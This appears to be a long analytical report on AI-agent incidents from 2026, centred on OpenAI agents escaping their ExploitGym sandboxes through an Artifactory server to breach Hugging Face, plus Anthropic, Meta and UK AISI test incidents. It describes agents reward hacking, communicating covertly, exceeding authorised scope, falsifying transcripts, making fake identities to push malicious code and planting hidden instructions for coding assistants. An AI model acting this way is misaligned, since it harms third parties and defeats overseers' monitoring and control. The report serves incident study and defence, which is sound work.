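Most of these finders sell security products or services, and their reports help to attract customers. Pillar's post, for example, recommends keeping records of which program used a file that an agent wrote, and Pillar sells a product that does this. Vendors confirmed most of the flaws, but the commercial motive probably affects which products the finders examine and how alarming they make the results sound. They often examine popular coding agents, which are easy to test on a laptop and familiar to buyers, but almost never a laboratory's private training environment, because outsiders can't reach it.

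Neither the CVE list nor the blogs include flaws that nobody reported, that a vendor fixed quietly, or that someone found and kept secret. Cursor appears in four of Pillar's seven reports, but it is not necessarily the least safe of the four tools, since Pillar may have spent more time on it.

The reports did reach readers beyond the finders' own customers. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a post from SANS Internet Storm Center, which warns network defenders about new threats, cites the ChatGPT channel in its discussion of the Hugging Face intrusion. It treats the two as independent weaknesses in OpenAI's sandboxes and advises defenders to check every route by which data could leave, including address lookups. Someone reading about the escaping model would therefore also learn about Check Point's work.

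The Cowork report had lost an important detail by the time it reached an incident monitor that policy researchers use. According to the AI-generated summary in the monitor's entry, OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), about 500,000 users were exposed before Anthropic addressed the issue. People who still ran Cowork on their own Macs could read that and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

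## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in each channel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Practitioners and alignment researchers both followed the case closely, and it appeared in CVE records, company notices, a Black Hat talk and an outside inquiry. These accounts mostly agree about the events but differ over what kind of failure it was. A reader who relied on only one would have missed a lot.

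### From the first message to the last report

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran internally so that agents could install software. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared one Artifactory credential. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

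The problem began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file on 12 May guessed that another agent might have it and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

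On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run used a second flaw to gain administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI reported the second flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

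Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That evening one of them started the board that agents would use to organise the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, 53 agents were posting on it within three hours. On 10 July an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. On 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and later that day they began running their own commands on those servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private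 code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's research systems. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. OpenAI's files contained credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after its breach, so both were probably investigating the same intruder.

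OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. CVE records for the Artifactory flaws appeared on 27 July, and OpenAI first publicly named Artifactory on 28 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI staff presented the case at Black Hat on 5 August, and OpenAI and METR each published a long report on 26 August.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how ExploitGym would score them. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out from public material how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They were looking for data on Hugging Face that would show how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. By METR's account, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

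### What each reader could learn

The table compares the main documents. Its first row describes what a CVE record is designed to hold.

| Document | Date in 2026 | Main readers | What it offers | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records, with JFrog's notice as vendor | 27 July for the records | Administrators who run Artifactory | The product, the kind of flaw and the versions to replace | What the agents wanted and how they worked together |
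| Hugging Face's account | From 16 July | Its users and other defenders | The way in, the scale, and what the intruder had left untouched | At first, whose model it was |
| OpenAI's first notice | 21 July | Press and public | OpenAI's responsibility and the models involved | The name of the vulnerable software; how long the agents had access |
| Black Hat talk | 5 August | Security practitioners | The message board, its start in training, and the break-in at OpenAI itself | Any outside check of the account |
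| OpenAI's technical report | 26 August | Both communities | Dated events, kinds of flaw, and lessons for each field | The number of agents involved |
| METR and Redwood's report | 26 August | Mainly alignment researchers | The agents' reasoning and cooperation | Safeguards, OpenAI's response, and events after 13 July |

Counts of the Artifactory CVE records vary between eight and nine. OpenAI's report doesn't settle the total, because it gives a CVE number for only one Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384. It also gives a CVE number for a Linux kernel flaw, already public, that agents used against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The higher count might include the Linux flaw by mistake, or JFrog might have added or withdrawn a record later.

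OpenAI's report describes only four or five of the Artifactory flaws in any detail, so an administrator would need the CVE records for a full list. But an alignment researcher who came across those records on 27 July would have had little reason to connect them with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had not yet named Artifactory.

Hugging Face wrote its notice as the victim of an attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the notice described an autonomous agent system that took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The Record, a security news site, reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or its software supply chain.

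Hugging Face also complained, usefully for other defenders, that safety filters on leading commercial models had blocked its staff from analysing more than 17,000 logged events because the logs contained attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and pointed out that the attacker had been "bound by no usage policy". METR's investigators had the same problem two weeks later, and OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Few victims of an attack could expect such help. OpenAI's report recommends wider use of AI in defence, but doesn't mention the problem with filters in its lessons for security.

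An alignment lead and a security engineer gave the Black Hat talk, so the practitioners in the room heard about the agents' reasoning as well as the flaws. The talk also spread much faster than Black Hat's recordings usually do, and Simon Willison was discussing a video of it within three days. Willison (2026) noticed that the speakers' timeline began with a training run on 7 May. He suspected that this was key to what went wrong, because training rewards whatever earns a good score. OpenAI later confirmed in its report that agents had started leaving notes during training.

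The technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. The security chapter warns that criminals may soon use coordinated groups of agents, and it recommends several independent controls instead of one strong barrier. The alignment chapter discusses reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. A practitioner who stopped after the security chapter would think mostly about future attackers and might not learn that OpenAI's own training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The narrative covers the 27 June decision to let the run continue, and the action plan lists the remedies for it, but neither lessons chapter mentions the decision.

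The press divided the material similarly. The excerpted account in CyberScoop, a security news site, follows the chain of credentials and flaws from the package server to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with the warnings OpenAI missed.

OpenAI and METR also differ slightly over what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had a language model classify 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the largest number joined. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to learn about the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check the labels closely, and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters to anyone who runs such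 tests, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them and are worried about how they will be scored.

### The case for a containment failure

In its diary on the incident, the SANS Internet Storm Center calls it a classic containment failure that relied on mundane techniques, and urges readers to be sceptical of an account written by the model's maker. Much of the evidence that it was a containment failure of this kind comes from OpenAI itself. The sandboxes depended on a complicated server with its own internet connection, and many workloads shared one credential for it. When agents broke into the server, OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about and put a rebuilt server back in the same position. All of this went against the advice Babcock and colleagues gave in 2017.

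Many of the agents' methods were ordinary too. They used credentials left in public places and took over a third party's application that required no password. They also adapted a published exploit for a known flaw to gain control of one of OpenAI's own machines. A security team that expected a patient human intruder would have prepared for all of this. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

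On this reading, the agents' motives hardly matter. OpenAI told a program to hack, removed its usual restraints and left it running for days next to a weak barrier. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued similarly in July that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get around restrictions and break into servers. He concluded that there had been no "rogue" agent and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness".

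There are also good reasons to distrust the company's account. A firm that sells capable models can benefit from a story in which a breach shows how capable they are, and managers look better if the cause is unexpected behaviour than if they failed to isolate a server. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It argues that words like "misaligned" and "rogue" hide decisions about design and management, and that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. This criticism applies to security practitioners as well as alignment researchers, because practitioners can also spend so long on the flaws that nobody asks who approved the set-up.

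### The case that the cause lay in what the models wanted

METR and OpenAI put more weight on what the agents were trying to do. METR found that the instructions limited each agent to one vulnerability in one target and included a warning that other approaches would fail. Breaking into Hugging Face was therefore outside the task, even though this was a hacking test. The agents often recognised this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

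Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including those that did supporting work such as searching for exposed credentials. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

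A weak sandbox explains how the agents could leave, but neither that nor ordinary reward hacking explains why hundreds of them spent a weekend on another company's servers. Some agents volunteered to help others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Others recruited volunteers and pressured them. In their reasoning, agents spoke of helping "peers" and the "collective". OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that this habit spread to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

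OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that some of this behaviour had been increasing for a while. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the break-in. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

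Outside experts can hold a version of this view without assuming that the models were malicious. NYU Tandon professor Justin Cappos says in the school's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue their goals by any available means unless developers train them not to. He adds that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own.

Some agents looked at the board and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. These agents recognized some limits, but they applied them more readily to the email than to the break-in.

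### Testing the two readings

SANS's description, "mundane", fits only part of what the agents did. OpenAI classes at least five of the flaws as previously unknown, three in Artifactory and two in Hugging Face's systems. They are of familiar kinds, such as mistakes in checking access tokens or processing untrusted files, but finding that many new ones within three weeks takes considerable skill. OpenAI's claim that this was the first known unauthorised attack by a group of agents is harder to assess, because other companies may not have noticed or disclosed similar attacks.

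The repair of 5 and 6 July provides a rough experiment. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known route to administrator rights and erased the message board, but it did not change the models' training. Within two days, agents found new ways to reach the internet and each other. This supports the view of METR and OpenAI, because the agents looked for another opening as soon as the old one closed. It also supports the view of SANS, because the repair left the sandboxes connected to a server that could reach the internet. After 20 July, OpenAI first cut off all outbound access for these workloads and later removed Artifactory from them. If it had done so on 6 July, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, even if the agents had kept looking for openings.

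The agents' tasks mattered a great deal too. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR cites the benchmark's authors as estimating that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore much more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

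$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47 \text{ times as likely.}$$

This gap may arise partly because agents with easier tasks finished before they had a reason to look around, but it still suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on circumstances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the number was at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the main board. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 comes from agents that had already found the board, most of them stuck on impossible tasks and many with large budgets, so it would be a poor estimate of how often the same model attacks someone during ordinary work.

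The evaluation used a light, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that this tendency could drop more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt that customers get.

Supporters of either reading can cite this result. To those who see a containment failure, it suggests that OpenAI ran a risky test without precautions it already had. But the sandbox flaws remained after OpenAI changed the prompt, so the large drop in break-ins suggests that much depended on whether agents went looking for those flaws, which is the point METR and OpenAI stress. The test changed the harness and the prompt together, so the published figure can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

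The result is also less certain than a single number suggests. OpenAI's technical report gives it twice, once for the ChatGPT harness and once for the harness of its coding agent, Codex, where it calls the experiments preliminary. The report omits the starting rate, the number of runs and the model's name. OpenAI had stopped all use of the main research model by 25 July, so the experiments may have used a different model.

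Even a reliable 100-fold drop would not be enough for a test of this size. Suppose that 3% of agents would compromise infrastructure under the light prompt and 0.03% under the production one. (The 3% is invented, since OpenAI has not published the real figure.) If 20,000 agents ran independently, the chance that at least one would do it is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.998.$$

About six agents would be expected to do it, compared with 600 before. That drop would help less here than in most settings, because one successful agent could post its method on a shared board where the others would find it. For a customer who runs a single agent, the same drop would reduce the risk from about one in 33 to one in 3,300, which is a much better reason to rely on it.

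The SANS reading is the better guide for running a sandbox, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to train the next model the same way or how to treat an agent that keeps asking for more access. OpenAI's repairs address both areas by isolating its sandboxes more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

### Warnings that stayed with one team

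In late May, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, responders saw the board and also found that Artifactory was being used as a route through the network. Yet according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the board's existence or significance on 5 and 6 July.

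The flaw was easier to report than the agents' cooperation because responders had a familiar procedure for it. Once they understood on 5 July that someone had broken into Artifactory, they revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable route and told JFrog the next day. OpenAI had no equally clear procedure for agents that were supposed to work alone but had started cooperating. Information about the cooperation could be lost without anyone hiding it, because it was not a vulnerability that JFrog could fix and it could easily look like part of the hacking test.

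The responders of 27 June shouldn't be judged too harshly in hindsight. ExploitGym is meant to produce hacking, so a security alert about network scanning during a run may seem routine. An alignment researcher would probably have been more alarmed by the messages than by the scan, because the agents had separate tasks and no approved way to communicate. A security engineer would have been more likely to see that the agents could get out through Artifactory. The decision not to stop the run needed both kinds of knowledge, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether any alignment researchers took part in it.

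OpenAI's wording changed over the following weeks. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) filed the event under "Security" and called it a "security incident during model evaluation". On a later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" because it involved the compromise of a platform. The company now sees the intrusion as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

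The company published two accounts on the same day that differ in how much they fault its response. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post uses "should have". The post's wording is a stronger admission of fault, which someone who read only the technical report would miss.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well they would recognise a different attack.

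The new response plan is meant to close the gap between teams. It defines which signs of misalignment staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the events of 27 June had been rated that severe, this rule would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

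### What the outside inquiry could not examine

METR and Redwood's report is the best check on OpenAI's account, but it covers only part of that account. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the investigators studied, since they saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. The investigators had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI handled the warnings.

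Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They could not run the main research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on staff to collect the data they asked for.

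On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit brought nearly 1,200 more, some overlapping with the first set. The investigators learned only after the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. They found clear cases in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

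To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found a definite or likely author for 99. With a sample of that size, up to about 5% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, so the investigators probably saw most of the cooperation during the period they studied.

The investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR acknowledges that its analysis agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have lied without being detected. Greenblatt, who had helped design Redwood's 2023 scheme for checking untrusted models, had to rely on a model he could not fully trust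 for this analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It withheld various quantities and some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that, apart from exceptions stated in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

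The account of the missed warnings therefore depends almost entirely on what OpenAI has said, so the scepticism that SANS recommends seems most useful here. Outsiders have counted the agents' messages and read their reasoning, but they have not examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June or what happened to the observations from late May. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, which may be able to obtain the internal records that would answer both questions.

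## Incidents first reported in laboratory documents

Hugging Face published its own account of the July 2026 intrusion, but many agent incidents have become public only because a laboratory or tester decided to describe them. One such report in early 2026 went largely unnoticed for about nine weeks. By August, security readers were hearing about new reports within hours, but they usually heard the first explanation of an incident, which could later be withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew one of its explanations six weeks after giving it.

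### Two cases before the summer of 2026

OpenAI's system card for o1-preview, published on 12 September 2024, describes a capture-the-flag task whose target program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a management service that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target and get the flag. OpenAI called this benign and compared it to ordinary system administration, but also said it showed elements of power seeking and of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as more access.

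Alignment writers began quoting the passage within days. Practitioners had less reason to pass it on, because the mistake was in OpenAI's private test environment and nobody else had anything to patch.

The second case took longer to spread, even though ordinary security monitoring had uncovered it. A team at Alibaba posted a paper on its ROME agent on 31 December 2025. Most of the paper concerns training infrastructure, but one passage describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. Staff first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred, and their times matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining, none of which its tasks required.

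The passage became widely known only in early March 2026, after a researcher posted an excerpt on social media and the press covered it. The headlines were about the mining, but the order of the investigation is probably more useful to a security team. Staff first looked for a human attacker because an agent in training had left the same traces that a human attacker would.

### Agents that reached the open internet

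On 30 July, Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. While looking for a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real one with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded they were real.

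Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the report the same day and noted that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A weak password is one organisation's mistake rather than a flaw in a product that others also run, so there would have been no vulnerability to list in a CVE record.

The Information reported Meta's incident before the company did, according to Willison, who also quotes Meta's statement. The statement blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing company that helped write the *AI Security Priorities* agenda. The error had let a Meta model reach the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta confirmed this on 5 August without naming the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).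 The Information had identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, released the month before.

The case reached politicians almost as quickly as it reached practitioners. That month Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question Meta's sandboxing, anomaly detection and procedure for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* listing also includes an entry for the incident, dated 5 August.

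*Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a joint British and American assessment from that summer of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in hacking ability. Like Dinaburg's escape test, it covers what a model can do when asked, not what it does unprompted. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Moonshot can't see most of the runs in which the model might exceed its limits.

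### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was a simulation, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. Anthropic changed its view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thinks the models' reasoning leaned towards the conclusion that let them continue, and that it should not have inferred a belief from a model's statements alone.

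The best evidence for the change comes from re-running the models from points within the original transcripts. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might do harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

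Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered the company. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

The first search had also missed a case from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this only in August, while collecting transcripts for an inquiry by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

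Anyone who read only the July coverage would have seen only the explanation that Anthropic later dropped. Axios, for example, described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation". Security readers could have heard of the revision. Paganini (2026), in *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, published on Security Affairs, had already attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to reward hacking as well as weak isolation. Soon afterwards, the site ran a headline about a Claude sandbox failure that showed how AI can "rationalize real-world harm".

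### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had been warning about related behaviour before its own incident. On 21 July it posted that it had found cheating in all of its hacking tests. Four days later, agents in one of those tests began to act against third parties.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

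In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub and proposed a malicious change to their code. It created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. Separately, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

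The maintainer refused the change. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent's reply to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no harm there.

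AISI learned of all this on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour. The agent could still respond to the public challenge, so the challenge must have come before AISI contained the incident. The maintainer had already realised by then that the code was not what it seemed, but could not have known that an AI agent in a government test had written it.

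AISI notified GitHub before publishing, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left and inform the users it had contacted. The August report doesn't give dates for those notices. If they went out by 4 August, the maintainer learned where the code came from within about ten days. An analysis of why the agent had attacked took until 23 October.

Axios covered the first report the same day in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and Willison quoted AISI's technical paper on his blog. The Record linked the case to the earlier cases and to questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment.

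Some details changed as news of the incident spread. Cyber Daily reported AISI as saying that the tasks had been set up without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had said this of only some runs, and had added that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. Without those qualifications, the incident looks much more like a simple set-up error.

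AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI resumed most testing around 1 October with tighter network controls and live monitoring, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

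### Why the agent attacked

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside its scope, one of them in depth, to assess what they reveal about the model's alignment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

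UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a longer study that focuses on the worst run. The researchers asked when the model said the maintainer was simulated, whether these statements affected its decision to attack, and whether it had any good reason to make them. They also asked whether other companies' models would do the same.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain how they replayed the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary to stay within its context window. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They let the model continue from there with a simulated internet. In separate trials, they asked it about the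 situation instead.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With 25 samples at that level, the true rate of continuing is very probably above 88%. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most attacks, but three of 25 runs still continued the attack, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

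The replay differed from the incident. The model's own summary had called the people it was targeting "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. This change should have made an attack less likely, so it strengthens the result. But a real operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions instead of the summary, and the model might take it more seriously there.

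Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's thinking "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though many human developers keep such a file. In some answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. If the model had merely been careless, it should also have made some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

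Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct, but its size varied with the wording of the question. Six of seven models often attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

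When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the reasons given were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's clean record may therefore reflect limited skill more than restraint.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagree about why newer models did better. One possible explanation is improved training, which Anthropic's September assessment had credited with a fall in biased reasoning. The other is that newer models are better at detecting an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it far more often. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in a test, so more tests of this kind can't distinguish between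 them.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Anthropic's September replication of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's figures for those two newer models are 1% and 0.3%, respectively. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within the permitted scope, which probably explains much of the difference. A practitioner deciding whether to trust Mythos 5.1 would form a very different view depending on which report they read first.

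### How much misconfiguration explains

The simplest account of these incidents is that someone set up a test badly. The table compares the three main disclosures of the summer.

| | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | Meta, 5 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models attacked real systems in three exercises | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code | A model exploited a vulnerability at another company |
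| Who was told | All affected parties | GitHub, the users contacted and other affected parties | Not stated in the quoted statement |
| Cause first given | Misconfiguration; models thought the internet was simulated | Model behaviour, with choices and errors in the set-up | Misconfiguration by a contractor |
| Later explanation | Also biased reasoning and recklessness | Motivated reasoning in Mythos 5 | None cited here |
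| Outside record | Published transcript; METR inquiry | Planned METR review | Entry in the AI Incident Database |

In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, the models were able to reach strangers because of misconfiguration. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and that seems right.

AISI's case doesn't fit this account, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and no agent broke out of the sandbox. The network worked as AISI had configured it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) draws the same contrast between Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. If "misconfigured" also covered decisions that turned out badly, it would apply to nearly every incident, because some stricter setting would almost always have prevented the incident.

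Misconfiguration also can't explain why models in similar set-ups behaved so differently. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If both had been equally prone to it, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would account for at most one of those ten runs is

$$\frac{\binom{43}{10} + 35\binom{43}{9}}{\binom{78}{10}} \approx 0.017.$$

The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't fully independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which may not have been spread evenly across the models. The other five models overstepped in none of their 44 runs. Together with the replays, in which the researchers controlled what each model knew, this is good evidence that the choice of model mattered.

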